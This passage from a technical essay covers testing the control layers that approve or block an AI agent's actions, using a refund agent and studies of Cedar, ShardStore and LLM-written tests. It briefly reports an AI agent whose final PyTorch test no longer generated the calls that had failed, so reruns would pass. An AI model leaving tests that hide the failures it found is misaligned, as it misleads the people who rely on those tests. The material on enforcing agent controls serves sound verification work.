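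If the tester discards mismatched pairs with Hypothesis's `assume` function, Hypothesis eventually stops with an error because it can't find enough valid inputs. If the tester instead puts the assertion inside an ordinary `if`, each mismatched pair counts as a pass, and the test reports 100 successes without reaching the assertion. The formula still holds for this second test, but q is now the fraction of all generated pairs that both match and trigger the fault, which is at most one in 40 million.

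Filtering works less well when valid inputs are rarer. Keles and colleagues say that for binary search trees, generating arbitrary trees and discarding the unsorted ones is enough to find every fault in a well-known set of examples. They say it works less well for red-black trees, which have to satisfy more conditions, and they call it hopeless for C programs free of undefined behavior. They also note that Rust's QuickCheck library and Racket's RackCheck library do not report how many inputs a test discarded, so the user may not notice that filtering is working badly.

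The remedy is to build valid inputs directly. The tester can draw one order and one amount, use them for both the refund and the approval, and then change a single field in some cases. This produces plenty of matching pairs as well as near misses, such as a $141 refund with an approval for $140. Near misses are the most likely to expose a faulty comparison.

A filter meant to be neutral can also hide faults. Naziri and colleagues describe a test of the PostgreSQL database that discards every query the server rejects. The test found a real discrepancy in how PostgreSQL picks a row from a window, but it could never detect the server wrongly rejecting a valid query. In another case, an AI agent writing tests for the machine-learning library PyTorch found and reported a failure, but its final test no longer generated the calls that had failed. Anyone who reran only that test would have seen it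 pass.

### Differential testing

The third property above needed a correct answer for one fixed policy. To get correct answers for arbitrary policies, the tester can write a reference model, which is a simple executable description of the right behavior, and compare the layer with it on every generated input. This is differential testing. For the refund rules, the model fits in a few lines:

```python
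def model(rules, amount):
    effects = {r.effect for r in rules if amount > r.above}
    if "allow" not in effects or "deny" in effects:
        return "deny"
    return "escalate" if "escalate" in effects else "allow"
```

The real layer also has to load policy files, validate snapshots, produce error messages and run fast. The model does none of this, so it is short enough to check by reading. The assertion is `decide(rules, amount) == model(rules, amount)`, and it can catch the `>=` mistake for any threshold in any policy if the generator often sets the amount equal to one of the thresholds. It can't catch a misunderstanding that went into both programs.

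The best-documented case is Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for authorization policies, on which Millstone and colleagues built their prototype. Each Cedar policy permits or forbids a kind of request. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does, much like the refund model without escalation. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cedar's developers wrote each main component twice, once in Rust for production and once as a model in Lean, a language in which programmers can also write mathematical proofs that a computer checks. The Lean model of the evaluator and authorizer has 897 lines, and the Rust code for the same parts has 4,877.

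The developers proved several properties of the Lean model. For example, a request is always denied if a forbid policy applies to it, and reordering or duplicating policies doesn't change the decision. Customers run the Rust code, which these proofs don't cover, so the developers generate millions of policies and requests, run them through both versions and compare the results. Each of these tests runs for six hours a day. For parts that have no model, such as the parser, the developers use ordinary property-based tests.

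| Method | Where the fault came to light | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| proof | proving that the validator always finishes | 1 |
| proof | proving that policies the validator accepts never cause type errors | 3 |
| differential testing | Rust and Lean authorizers disagree | 6 |
| differential testing | Rust and Lean validators disagree | 4 |
| property-based testing | printing a policy and parsing it again changes it | 6 |
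| property-based testing | reformatting a policy changes it | 2 |
| property-based testing | a policy the validator accepted causes a type error | 3 |

All four faults that proof uncovered were in the validator, which checks policies for errors before anyone uses them. One made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Random testing had missed it because, as Disselkoen and colleagues explain, the chance of generating such an input is extremely low. Here q was so small that no practical n would have helped, but a proof doesn't depend on q.

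Random testing found 21 faults, many of them in details that a proof about the model would not have covered. For example, the model and the Rust version measured string length in different units, and the Rust version accepted a form of IP address that the model rejected. A disagreement does not show which side is wrong. In at least one case it was the model, which rejected a valid IPv6 address. The string-length problem was in the design, and the developers dropped the feature because they decided it confused users more than it helped them.

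Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine faults that their random tests missed. In three cases, including the endless loop, the generator never produced an input that triggered the fault. One of these three faults was in the operator that checks whether a user belongs to a group, a core operation in an authorization system. Three more involved malformed policies or schemas, which the tests did not systematically produce because the policy generator builds only syntactically correct policies. The other three were in functions that no test called.

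Generating policies, data and requests independently would have caused the same problem as with refunds and approvals. Most policies would have referred to users or attributes that didn't exist, and the tests would mainly have exercised the error handling. So the developers generate a schema first, then data that fits it, and then policies and requests that refer to the data. The tests reached every line of the code, but in a typical run 35.5% of the conditions in the generated policies were still just "true" or "false", which tested almost nothing. A new expression generator reduced that share to 9.7%.

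According to Ng and colleagues, the Cedar team needed about six months to write a working draft of its generator by hand. The generator had around 5,400 lines, and the team has changed it in 39 of the 41 months since its release. The team repeatedly adjusted it to control how many combinations of user type, action and resource type a schema allows. Ng and colleagues instead derived a generator automatically from a formal description of valid policies. They proved facts about its output, including that at least 27% of the schemas allow more than one combination, as long as the settings permit it.

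Cedar's developers save a reduced set of generated cases and rerun them on every code change. These reruns caught several faults in new features before the daily random tests would have reached them.

### How well the tests find faults

Cedar is one project with an unusually careful team. *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) provides broader evidence. Ravi and Coblenz examined 426 Python programs that use Hypothesis and measured the test suites of 40 projects with mutation testing, which plants small faults in the code and counts how many the suite detects. On average, a property-based test found about 50 times as many planted faults as a unit test. When they varied the number of inputs, 76% of the faults that the tests found turned up within the first 20.

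Judging by that last number, Hypothesis's default of 100 is enough for many faults, but the number covers only faults that some test eventually found. A fault with a q of 0.002% would most likely be missing from the calculation. The factor of 50 is also an average over very different tests. Tests that look for exceptions, check types or check that a collection contains an item were more than 19 times as effective as the other kinds. The refund tests compare verdicts, which puts them among the less effective kinds, so 50 is probably too high for them.

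Counting per test also doesn't show whether property-based tests find faults that the rest of a suite would miss. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) examines this for four modules that already had hand-written tests. Its property-based tests were between 6 and 33 times as efficient per test, roughly in line with Ravi and Coblenz. But out of 366 planted faults, they caught only three that the hand-written tests missed. Both results can hold because a few property-based tests can catch the same faults as many example tests, and if the example tests already exist, there may be few faults left to find. Four modules are a small sample, but a shop with no tests for its refund layer stands to gain more from property-based testing than one with a thorough suite.

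Naziri and colleagues compared two tools that use language models to write tests. They ran both on ten programs in five areas: machine-learning libraries, databases, system software, compilers, and engines that serve language models. Proptest-AI gives a model the documentation of one feature and prompts it for tests. Agentic-PBT uses a coding agent, which also reads the source code, runs its tests and revises those it judges to be false alarms. Both tools wrote tests for the same 30 randomly chosen features of each program, once with Claude Opus 5 and once with GLM-5.3-Flash.

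With Opus 5, Agentic-PBT wrote 2,352 tests and Proptest-AI wrote 6,853, at a cost of about $650 to $670 per tool. Most of the test failures were false alarms. Two of the researchers checked 30 failures from each tool and found that 9 of Agentic-PBT's were real (30%, 95% interval 17% to 48%) and 4 of Proptest-AI's were (13%, 95% interval 5% to 30%). The samples are too small to say which tool is more accurate.

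In a separate, larger search, the researchers ran Agentic-PBT on 742 features and had a model discard the likely false alarms. They read and reproduced the remaining faults themselves before reporting them, and reported 180 in all. When the paper was written, maintainers had confirmed 109, rejected 3 and not yet ruled on 68. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed faults, so 65 were new. Few reports were rejected, despite the many false alarms in the first experiment, because a person had read each one before it went out. A shop that let a model write its refund tests would also need someone to check the faults those tests reported.

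The study compares Agentic-PBT with fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and mostly watch for crashes, but not with property-based tests written by people. In 12 hours on two compilers, the fuzzer MetaMut found 23 crashes and Agentic-PBT found 4, with no overlap. But only 24 of the 180 reported faults were crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions. In the other 156, the program ran normally and returned a wrong result. None of the study's ten programs is an agent control layer, but a control layer would fail in the same way if it allowed a refund it should have denied.

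## What do stateful tests find that single-call tests miss?

Three of the shop's four rules (approvals, the session total and stop orders) depend on what happened earlier in the session. The tests in the previous section called `decide` only once per case, so they could not catch mistakes in handling earlier events. A stateful test generates sequences of operations and checks the system after each step.

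### The parts of a stateful test

In Hypothesis, a stateful test is a class with one method for each operation. The library chooses which methods to call, in what order and with what arguments. *Stateful tests*, the library's guide, describes this as generating entire tests, whereas an ordinary property-based test generates only data. By default, Hypothesis tries 100 sequences of up to 50 steps.

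For the refund agent, the system under test is the host with the control layer inside it, connected to a mock payment service. Suppose the agent submits a refund, the host holds it if it needs approval, and the agent submits it again once a supervisor has approved it. A test in whole dollars could look like this:

```python
class Model:                                     # the reference model
    def __init__(self):
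        self.held, self.approved = set(), Counter()
        self.total, self.stopped = 0, False

    def submit(self, order, amount):
        if self.stopped or self.total + amount > 500:
            return "deny"
        if amount > 100:
            if self.approved[order, amount] == 0:
                self.held.add((order, amount))
                return "hold"
            self.approved[order, amount] -= 1    # single use
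        self.total += amount
        return "pay"

class RefundTest(RuleBasedStateMachine):
    amounts = Bundle("amounts")

    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.bank = MockPayments()
        self.host = RefundHost(self.bank)        # the system under test
        self.model = Model()

    @rule(target=amounts, dollars=st.integers(1, 500))
    def new_amount(self, dollars):
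        return dollars

    @rule(order=st.sampled_from([1042, 1043]), amount=amounts)
    def submit(self, order, amount):
        expected = self.model.submit(order, amount)
        assert self.host.submit(order, amount) == expected

    @precondition(lambda self: len(self.model.held) > 0)
    @rule(data=st.data())
    def approve(self, data):
        refund = data.draw(st.sampled_from(sorted(self.model.held)))
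        self.model.held.remove(refund)
        self.model.approved[refund] += 1
        self.host.approve(*refund)

    @rule()
    def stop(self):
        self.model.stopped = True
        self.host.stop()

    @invariant()
    def payments_are_right(self):
        assert self.bank.total() == self.model.total
        assert self.bank.total() <= 500
```

The methods marked `@rule` are the operations. The agent performs `submit`, and the shop's staff perform `approve` and `stop`. The remaining rule, `new_amount`, only puts numbers into a bundle, a pool of values that later steps can reuse. Without the bundle, the test would draw a new amount for each submission and rarely submit the same refund twice, so it would hardly ever reach a payment above $100.

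A precondition states when an operation makes sense. A supervisor can approve a refund only if one is on hold, so Hypothesis picks `approve` only when there is one. The guide recommends preconditions over the `assume` function from the previous section, because with `assume` a sequence can reach a point where few or none of its possible steps are usable.

The test sends every operation to both the host and the reference model and compares their responses. The method marked `@invariant` runs after every step. It reads the total from the payment service because a faulty host could return "hold" and pay anyway. The method's second line doesn't rely on the model, so it catches a session total above $500 even if the host and the model contain the same mistake.

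As with Cedar, the fault behind a mismatch may be in the model. The guide's example compares a small database with a Python dictionary, which serves as the model. If someone deletes the line that removes values from the dictionary, the database is still correct, but Hypothesis reports a failure. It shows a five-call program that creates a key and a value, saves them, deletes them and checks whether the database and dictionary match.

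### An approval for the wrong amount

Suppose the host files approvals under the order number alone. The stateful test soon finds a sequence where the host pays and the model holds. It might be forty steps long, with refunds on both orders, but Hypothesis can shrink it to three operations:

1. `submit(1042, $101)`: the host holds the refund, as it should.
2. `approve(1042, $101)`: the supervisor approves it.
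3. `submit(1042, $102)`: the host finds an approval for order 1042 and pays, while the model returns "hold".

Hypothesis can't drop the approval, because the host would then correctly hold the $102. It can't drop the first submission either, because the supervisor would then have no held refund to approve. The amounts are $101 and $102 because those are the two smallest whole-dollar amounts that need approval. The error here is only one dollar, but the same code would pay $480 on the same approval.

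Tests that make one call to a fresh host all pass because there are no approvals on file, so the host's faulty lookup never matters. The host holds every refund above $100 and pays every smaller one. Tests of the control layer may pass too. If the host sends the layer the full approval, with its order and amount, the near-miss cases from the previous section can catch a bad comparison inside the layer. But if the host does the comparison and sends only the fact that an approval exists, the layer's tests can miss the fault because its verdict is correct for the wrong information it received.

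### Two refunds at the same time

The second fault can occur even when every approval is correct. Suppose a supervisor has approved two $300 refunds, one for order 1042 and one for order 1043. The host handles requests in parallel. For each refund, it reads the session total, gets a verdict from the layer, then pays the refund and records the payment.

| Step | Refund on order 1042 | Refund on order 1043 | Total paid |
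|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | check: $0 + $300 is within $500, `allow` | | $0 |
| 2 | | check: $0 + $300 is within $500, `allow` | $0 |
| 3 | pay and record | | $300 |
| 4 | | pay and record | $600 |

Both verdicts are correct for the snapshots they were based on, so no test that checks one verdict at a time can detect the fault. The stateful test above misses it too, because each call to `submit` finishes before the next one starts.

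If the host computes the new total during the check but records it after the payment, it records a total of $300 after each refund. The shop has then paid $600, but its record shows $300. Another approved refund of $200 would bring the payments to $800.

Controlling the order of the steps exposes this fault far more often than running the two refunds in real threads. If the time from check to record is 20 milliseconds and each refund starts at a random moment in a ten-second test, the threads overlap in about 0.4% of runs. To control the order, the tester can split `submit` into one operation that checks and another that pays and records, and let the generator mix them. Two refunds with two steps each can run in six orders, four of which reach $600. If the generator picks at random which refund moves next, half of the runs expose the fault.

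Splitting the operation by hand means changing the host's code for the test. Some tools avoid this by taking over the scheduling of threads. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes two that the team used on ShardStore, a storage program in Amazon's S3 service. Loom tries every relevant order of the steps in a small piece of code. Even a fairly small test of the whole of ShardStore has tens of thousands of steps, far too many for Loom, so the team wrote Shuttle, which samples orders at random.

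A test of parallel refunds also needs a different oracle, because either refund is allowed to come first. The usual condition is linearizability, which requires the results to match those of running the operations one at a time in some order. For the two $300 refunds, one is paid and the other denied in every such order. The test can therefore accept a run that pays either refund alone and reject a run that pays both.

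To prevent the fault, the host must record the first refund before it checks the second. Millstone and colleagues state that, for any rule that depends on history, evaluation and commit must happen one at a time for the relevant key. A host that takes one lock per order would still pay both refunds, because they are on different orders. The limit applies to the session, so the lock has to cover the session.

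### The state that the host keeps

In both examples, the fault was in the host's code, not the control layer. A stateless layer such as ACS relies on the host to keep track of what happened earlier. In Microsoft's toolkit, the host is a separate layer called Agent OS, which calls ACS and enforces its verdicts. If the policy restricts where data may flow, the host must also track where each piece of data came from.

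So a test suite for ACS alone, however thorough, can't detect an approval stored under the wrong key or a payment recorded too late. The tests have to run the code that records approvals and spending. For each field in the snapshot that can change during a session, the stateful test needs an operation that changes it. For example, if no operation issues a stop order, a host that always reports "no stop order" will pass every sequence.

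ACS has a policy type named `test` that helps with part of this by giving fixed answers in place of a real policy. A tester could set it to deny everything, or to escalate everything with no approval backend available, and check in each case that no money reaches the mock payment service. These runs test only whether the host enforces those answers, so the runs that check approvals and totals need the shop's real policy.

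### Retries, crashes and late approvals

Networks deliver messages twice, and machines stop at bad moments. A stateful test can include such events as further operations.

| Added operation | What should happen | A fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| A payment times out and the host tries again | the customer receives one refund | every attempt creates a new payment |
| The supervisor's approval arrives twice | it counts as one approval | a second refund goes out on the duplicate |
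| The approval arrives after its deadline | the refund stays denied | the late approval revives it |
| A stop order arrives between check and payment | no payment | the host looked for a stop order only at the check |
| The shop changes its policy while a refund is on hold | the new policy applies | the host pays under the old policy |
| The host crashes between paying and recording | the restarted host accounts for the payment | the session total restarts too low |

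For expiry, the test replaces the clock with one that an operation can move forward, so no run has to wait thirty minutes. This makes it easy to generate sequences such as "expire, then approve" and "reject, then approve". In the design of Millstone and colleagues, a held call ends in exactly one of three ways: approved, rejected or expired. The first final decision stands, and an approval after the deadline does not override expiry. Their released prototype neither stores an expiry as final nor cancels an old held call when the policy changes. This can't cause a wrong payment because the prototype never resumes a held call, but both sequences would be obvious tests for a version that did.

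A crash between two steps is harder to handle, because either order can fail. A host that crashes after paying but before recording the payment restarts with no record of it and may pay again. If the host records the payment first and then crashes, the record shows a payment that the customer may never receive. Millstone and colleagues point out that a durable log can stop two decisions on the same call from both taking effect, but can't prove that the payment happened exactly once. They require a safeguard such as an idempotency key, an identifier sent with the payment instruction so that the payment service can detect and ignore a repeat. The mock service in the test must treat these keys as the real one does, or a host that never sends a key could pass.

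After a crash, the reference model can't determine whether the payment went out. The same uncertainty arises in ShardStore's tests when a simulated disk fails in the middle of an operation. Bornholt and colleagues chose not to track every possible outcome because the number of outcomes grows too fast. Instead, after an injected disk failure, their test sets a flag that loosens the comparison so that a read may return nothing but never the wrong data. For refunds, the corresponding rule would let the host refuse or delay a refund after a failure but never pay it twice. A looser check can hide unrelated faults, so the ShardStore team also runs the tests with the strict comparison and no injected failures.

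### Trying every case in a small model

Testing random sequences of operations can miss the sequence that exposes a bug. Four operations allow more than a million different ten-step sequences. But many sequences lead to the same state, so a program that records which states it has visited needs to explore each one only once. If the system is small enough, the program can explore every state.

The two $300 refunds can be modeled as a system in which each refund is new, checked, paid or denied, and a check succeeds only if the other refund has not been paid yet. Starting with both refunds new, the system can reach 11 states, including one that breaks the limit because both refunds are paid. A search that explores the shortest paths first reaches that state in four steps: check, check, pay, pay. If each refund's check and payment happen in a single step, the system can reach only five states,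 and none of them breaks the limit. Examining all five states proves that the limit holds in this model, which no number of random runs could do.

Exhaustive testing of real code is possible too if the code's behavior depends on few enough things. *Co-Sight Harness* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for long business workflows in which a state machine decides which stage may follow which. The reference version has four states (idle, processing, review and done), so there are 16 possible transitions, counting those from a state to itself. The specification permits five. The test tried all 16, with a fresh log each time. The code accepted the five permitted transitions and rejected the other 11, and the log read back unchanged.

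This test covers all sixteen pairs, so it is complete for single transitions and doesn't depend on a generator. But it checks only one transition at a time. The design of Wang and colleagues also limits failed work to three rounds of rework, so whether another round is legal depends on how many came before. Testing the sixteen transitions separately can't check that limit. According to the paper, the released runtime treats this limit as a design contract and doesn't enforce it.

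Soni's check of Antahkarana covers sequences, but in a model of the runtime rather than the runtime itself. The model includes the time steps, the verdicts, the single-use tokens, the component that carries out actions and the supervisor who can halt the agent. A program explored all 291 states the model can reach and found no violation of the three invariants. The check finishes in seconds, so the developers can run it on every change.

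The number 291 depends on how small Soni made the model. The model's states would not include a fault that appears only with more simultaneous actions than the model contains. The model also leaves out the risk scorer, and the check would pass even if the runtime's code did something the model doesn't allow.

Trace replay is meant to narrow that last gap. A trace records what happened in one run, and replay feeds it to the model step by step. If the model doesn't allow a step, either the code or the model is wrong, and the build fails. Soni reports that the model accepted all one million replayed traces and rejected a hand-made trace in which an action bypassed the control component.

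However, the million traces were all synthetic and legal, so a checker that accepted everything would get the same score. The result is good evidence that the model isn't too strict, because a model that wrongly forbade some normal behavior would probably have rejected at least one trace. In this part of the evidence, only the single hand-made trace tests whether the model is strict enough. To learn about the runtime's code, a tester has to replay traces recorded from it, preferably during runs designed to provoke faults. Soni describes replaying recorded traces as part of the method, but the million traces were not recorded ones. Even a recorded trace would omit any action that the runtime didn't log.

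For the refund host, the two approaches complement each other. The small model can cover every interleaving of two refunds, an approval and a stop order, but with perhaps only three different amounts. The random test runs the actual code with all 500 amounts, including any special case at $250 that nobody put in the model.

### What it means to conform

So far the tests have compared the host's answer with the model's answer and required the two to be equal. That is too strict when the specification leaves a choice open, as it does with two refunds competing for the last $500. The theory of model-based testing has a more general definition, the ioco relation (short for input-output conformance), which the computer scientist Jan Tretmans introduced in the 1990s. In symbols, an implementation i conforms to a specification s if

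out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ) for every trace σ of s.

Here σ is a sequence of inputs and outputs that the specification allows, and out(…) is the set of outputs that may come next. In words, after any such sequence, the implementation may produce only outputs that the specification permits at that point.

After `submit(1042, $101)`, `approve(1042, $101)` and `submit(1042, $102)`, the refund specification permits the host only to hold the second refund. The faulty host pays it, so it doesn't conform. With the two $300 refunds, the specification permits either one to win. A host that always favors the lower order number conforms, because each of its responses has to be permitted but it doesn't have to produce every permitted response.

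The definition treats silence as an output. If the specification requires the host to pay next, a host that does nothing fails. In practice, the tester sets a time limit after which the host counts as silent. Treating silence as an output catches some of the excessive blocking that a safety rule alone would allow. But a host that denies everything still conforms if the specification allows a denial at every point.

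The condition covers only histories that are in the specification. If the shop's specification includes no history in which a supervisor withdraws an approval, a host may do anything after a withdrawal and still conform. There are also usually infinitely many histories, so a finite test run can show that a host fails to conform but can't show that it conforms.

### What the method found in Amazon's ShardStore

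No one has published a study of this kind on an agent control layer of comparable size, so the best evidence comes from storage. ShardStore keeps customers' data on disks for Amazon S3, and it held hundreds of petabytes when Bornholt and colleagues wrote about it. They count the implementation as correct if the model allows all of its observable behavior, which is close to Tretmans's definition.

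The implementation has about 44,000 lines of Rust, and the reference models have 450. The index is an elaborate tree structure on disk, but its model is an ordinary hash table. The tests include reads, writes, reboots and the background task that reclaims disk space. In the model, these background operations do nothing, and the tests check that the real ones never change the stored data either. Before each release, the team runs tens of millions of random sequences of these operations.

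The generator favours keys that an earlier step wrote and sizes close to a disk page, where faults are common. Copying the mix of operations and sizes from real customer traffic had no effect, so a tester may gain little from copying the shop's ordinary refund requests.

The work stopped 16 faults from reaching production.

| Kind of fault | Faults | How the team found them | One example |
|---|---|---|---|
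| wrong result without a crash | 5 | random sequences | reclaiming space could lose data after a temporary read error |
| wrong result after a crash | 5 | random sequences with crashes | reclaiming space could lose data if a crash coincided with an unlucky random identifier |
| wrong result or deadlock with parallel operations | 6 | controlled scheduling | listing items while another operation removed them |

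Eleven of the 16 are in the last two rows, and the example in the first row needed a disk error at the right moment. A single-call test of a healthy system would have had little chance of finding any of these twelve.

One of the parallel faults has the same structure as the $600 session. A background task wrote index entries to a new place on disk. Before it recorded their location, the task that reclaims space scanned the same region, found data that no record pointed to, and discarded it. Each task was correct by itself. The developers fixed the fault by making the first task lock the region until it had updated the record.

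In practice, shrinking reduced one failing sequence from 61 operations, including nine crashes and 14 writes totalling 226 KiB, to six operations, including one crash and two writes totalling two bytes. The fault was in the reference model, which the test had not updated correctly after a crash. Another of the 16 faults was also in a model.

The study has no control group, so it doesn't show how many of the 16 faults additional conventional tests would have caught. ShardStore also has nearly 20,000 lines of conventional tests, and the paper describes some of the faults as having evaded traditional testing. The count of 16 may also be too low, because it leaves out faults that developers found on their own machines before submitting their code.

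Bornholt and colleagues report one fault that their tests should have caught but missed. It was in code that runs only when a cache doesn't contain the requested item, and every test used such a large cache that this almost never happened. A person found the fault while reviewing the code, and the tests found it once the cache was made smaller. The refund test would have the same weakness if someone raised the session limit to $50,000 for convenience, since hardly any sequence would reach it.

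The team also doesn't test crashes during parallel operations. They check the two separately because they found no effective automated way to check both at once. In the refund host, the untested case is a crash while two approved refunds are in progress, after which the restarted host has to determine which of them it has already paid.

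## Could the test suite have failed?

The ShardStore tests passed while the oversized cache kept them from running the faulty code. A pass is evidence that code is correct only if the same suite would probably have failed on faulty code.

Suppose the shop thinks there is a 20% chance that its refund layer contains a serious fault. The test suite always passes if the code is correct, and it passes with probability m if the code is faulty. After a pass, the chance that there is a fault is

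0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8).

If m is 1, the suite can't detect the fault, and the chance that the fault is present is still 20%. That chance falls to 11% if m is 0.5, and to about 1% if m is 0.05. The number of tests matters only through its effect on m. To estimate m roughly, a tester can break the code on purpose and see whether the suite fails.

### Planting faults in one line

In a mutation test, the tester makes one small change to the code, reruns the whole suite and records whether any test fails. The changed copy is called a mutant, and the suite catches it if at least one test fails. The tester then restores the original line and tries the next change. Ravi and Coblenz measured the suites of 40 Python projects this way.

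The refund layer enforces the session limit with this line, which works in cents:

```python
if total + amount > 50_000: return "deny"
```

Suppose the suite has three examples for the condition. A $20 refund gets `allow` when nothing has been paid so far. An approved $140 refund gets `allow` when $300 has been paid. An $80 refund gets `deny` when $440 has been paid. The tester tries seven changes to the condition.

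| Mutated condition | Effect | Three examples | After adding two boundary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total + amount < 50_000` | denies refunds within the limit | caught | caught |
| `total - amount > 50_000` | the limit never applies | caught | caught |
| `amount > 50_000` | ignores earlier refunds | caught | caught |
| `False` | no limit | caught | caught |
| `total + amount >= 50_000` | denies a total of exactly $500.00 | missed | caught |
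| `total + amount > 50_001` | allows a total of $500.01 | missed | caught |
| `total + amount >= 50_001` | none | missed | missed |

All three examples run the line, and together they produce both of its outcomes, so a code coverage tool would report it as fully covered. They still miss two faults. The tester then adds two tests in which $420 has already been paid. The layer must allow an $80.00 refund in the first and deny an $80.01 refund in the second. These tests catch both faults.

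The last mutant is equivalent to the original, because a whole number of cents is above 50,000 exactly when it is at least 50,001. No test can pass on one version and fail on the other, so the tester leaves this mutant out of the count. The suite therefore scores 4 out of 6 before the new tests and 6 out of 6 after them.

No program can recognize every equivalent mutant, so a person often has to judge the survivors. If that person mistakes a real fault for an equivalent mutant and excludes it, the score rises. A correct judgment can also become wrong later. If the shop began converting currencies and allowed fractions of a cent, the original would deny a total of 50,000.5 cents and the last mutant would allow it.

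The same method works on the host. If the tester edits the host so that it pays after a denial, every test of the layer's code will still pass, because that code hasn't changed. But at least one test that reads the mock payment service should fail. If none does, the suite doesn't check whether the host obeys the layer.

### Who chose the faults

Millstone and colleagues planted faults in their own control layer, Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE). Their conformance record covers 25 obligations across 352 cells of a test grid. The tests caught all 20 non-equivalent mutants of individual processing stages and all three mutants of the full pipeline that changed its behavior.

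Two more mutants were "equivalent on that grid". This is weaker than equivalence, because code that gives the same results in 352 cells could still differ elsewhere. Even if both were real faults, the tests would have caught 23 of 25.

The paper describes the mutations as targeted at the logic that combines policy rules, but it doesn't report who selected them or how many candidates there were. Catching all 23 chosen mutations is weaker evidence than catching every mutation made by a tool that edits each line mechanically, because the tool would also produce faults that nobody thought of. The chosen mutations are still relevant, since the paper's main claims are about how rules combine. The conformance checks also confirm that a matching policy changes the exchange between agent and backend. Without that check, a test could pass because its policy never took effect.

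Two of OBPE's operators have only synthetic tests. One drops a field from a write request, and the other moves a number to a permitted bound. The released configurations for Jira and ServiceNow can't trigger either operator, because they don't declare which fields are safe to omit or which direction is restrictive. If the shop used the second operator to cut a $600 refund to $500, it would depend on code tested only with invented declarations.

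The conformance grid also leaves out a path that the benchmark used. In 116 of the benchmark's main trials, the mock backend fell back to a simpler evaluation after OBPE had combined the agent's query with the policy's conditions. The fallback broadened a filter in 65 of these trials and lost the sort order in the rest. The fault was in the mock, not OBPE, and excluding these trials barely changed the results. But none of the 23 planted faults covered a backend that mishandles the combined query.

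Soni plants faults in the small model of Antahkarana rather than in its code. For each of three invariants, a broken version of the model permits the step the invariant forbids. The checker must reject this version and return the shortest sequence of steps that leads to the violation.

| Broken model | Invariant it violates | Steps to the violation |
|---|---|---|
| an action bypasses the control component | INV-1 | 4 |
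| the agent acts after a stop | INV-4 | 8 |
| the agent uses a token twice | INV-5 | 5 |

The project's test suite includes these checks, so if someone accidentally changed the checker to accept everything, the build would fail. But Soni wrote the invariants, the model and the broken versions, and each broken version contains about the most direct violation possible. Catching them shows that the checker can report a violation, but gives little information about whether it would catch subtler faults, such as a token that expires one tick late. All three faults are in the model, so they don't test whether the suite would detect the same faults in the runtime's code.

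### Removing a whole mechanism

*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses larger faults. Its control layer supervises agents that change engineering designs, such as the design of a battery's cooling plate. The layer decides whether a change may enter the official version of the design, called the baseline.

The researchers wrote 29 hazardous cases and ran them through four versions of the system. The version that treats every report of success as true accepted all 29. Two versions with some of the usual safeguards accepted 26 and 22, and the full version accepted none. The weaker versions' results show that the cases can distinguish a poor control layer from a better one. If all four versions had accepted none, the results would have given no evidence that the added checks help.

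They then removed one mechanism at a time from the full version and reran the cases written for it.

| Mechanism removed | Hazardous cases now accepted |
|---|---|
| checks on the plan and the order of its steps | 6 of 6 |
| inspection of what the tool really changed | 4 of 4 |
| a last check that the baseline hasn't moved | 3 of 4 |
| tracing which results depend on a changed part | 2 of 4 |
| checks for evidence that shares one faulty source | 1 of 4 |

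In the last row, other mechanisms still blocked three of the four cases. This overlap is useful in operation, but it means those three cases would pass even if the shared-source check did nothing, so only one case tests that check. The refund shop would have the same problem if it tested its stop order with refunds that also exceed the session limit, because the layer would deny them even if the stop order did nothing.

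Another of their experiments randomly hides facts that the control layer needs. The correct response is to put the change on hold, and the layer never accepted a hazardous change. To check that the experiment could detect a failure, Wang and colleagues built a version that treats missing facts as favorable. When each fact had a 20% chance of being hidden, this version accepted a hazardous change in 48 of 200 runs. When the chance was 1%, it did so in 2 of 200. At that failure rate, a test of 100 runs would miss the fault about 37% of the time, so a clean result at the 1% setting is much weaker evidence than one at 20%.

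Mutation testing removes or alters existing checks, so it can't reveal a check that nobody wrote. In a later set of 30 tasks, the published requirements called for a cooling plate with twelve channels, each 1.6 mm wide. One task produced a plate with twelve channels that were 2.4 mm wide. The control layer checked channel count, wall thickness and mounting-hole count, but not channel width, and it accepted the plate into a test baseline. A mutation test could still have scored 100%, because there was no width check to alter.

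### When the expected answer is wrong too

If a test's oracle contains the same error as the code, no input can expose the error.

The .NET and Rust versions of Microsoft's ACS use the same core, so comparing them can't reveal an error in it. The comparison does test the .NET binding, the code that passes data between .NET and the core. If a tester breaks the binding so that it loses the refund amount, their results differ and the comparison fails.

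A programmer who writes both the code and its tests can create the same dependence. Suppose the programmer reads "above $100" as "$100 or more". The code then escalates a refund of exactly $100.00, and the test expects it to. Changing `>=` to `>` makes the test fail, so mutation testing credits the suite with catching a mutant, even though the mutant is the correct program. Mutation scores measure how well tests detect changes to the current code, on the assumption that the current code is right.

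A language model that writes both code and tests can build the same misreading into both. If it derives the expected answers from the code, the tests describe what the program does instead of what it should do. A second review by the same model is only a partial safeguard, since the model may repeat the mistake for the same reason. In one of Wang and colleagues' suites, the same AI derived and reviewed the expected answers for 48 cases. On the first run, 16 of them disagreed with the system's results, mainly because the answers confused what the control layer decides with whether the change takes effect. After the researchers separated the two, all 48 agreed. Wang and colleagues treat this as a rerun on known cases and don't count it as evidence about unseen faults.

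The set of 30 tasks produced a worse kind of agreement. One task moved the mounting holes of a metal bracket by 10 mm, and its author labeled the result a valid repair. The centers of the far holes were then at 115 mm on a 120 mm plate. With a hole radius of 3.2 mm, the material left at the edge was

120 − 115 − 3.2 = 1.8 mm,

and the requirement was at least 4 mm. The tool's own record also contained a field stating that the mounting interface had not been preserved. But the recovery code looked for the status in a different place from where the tool had written it, found nothing there and concluded that there was no violation. It allowed the repair. The expected answer was "allow" as well, so the test passed.

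| State of the code | Matches with the 30 expected answers | The bracket |
|---|---|---|
| original | 24 | wrongly allowed |
| after adding the missing channel-width check | 25 | wrongly allowed |
| after fixing where the code looks for the status | 24 | correctly rejected |

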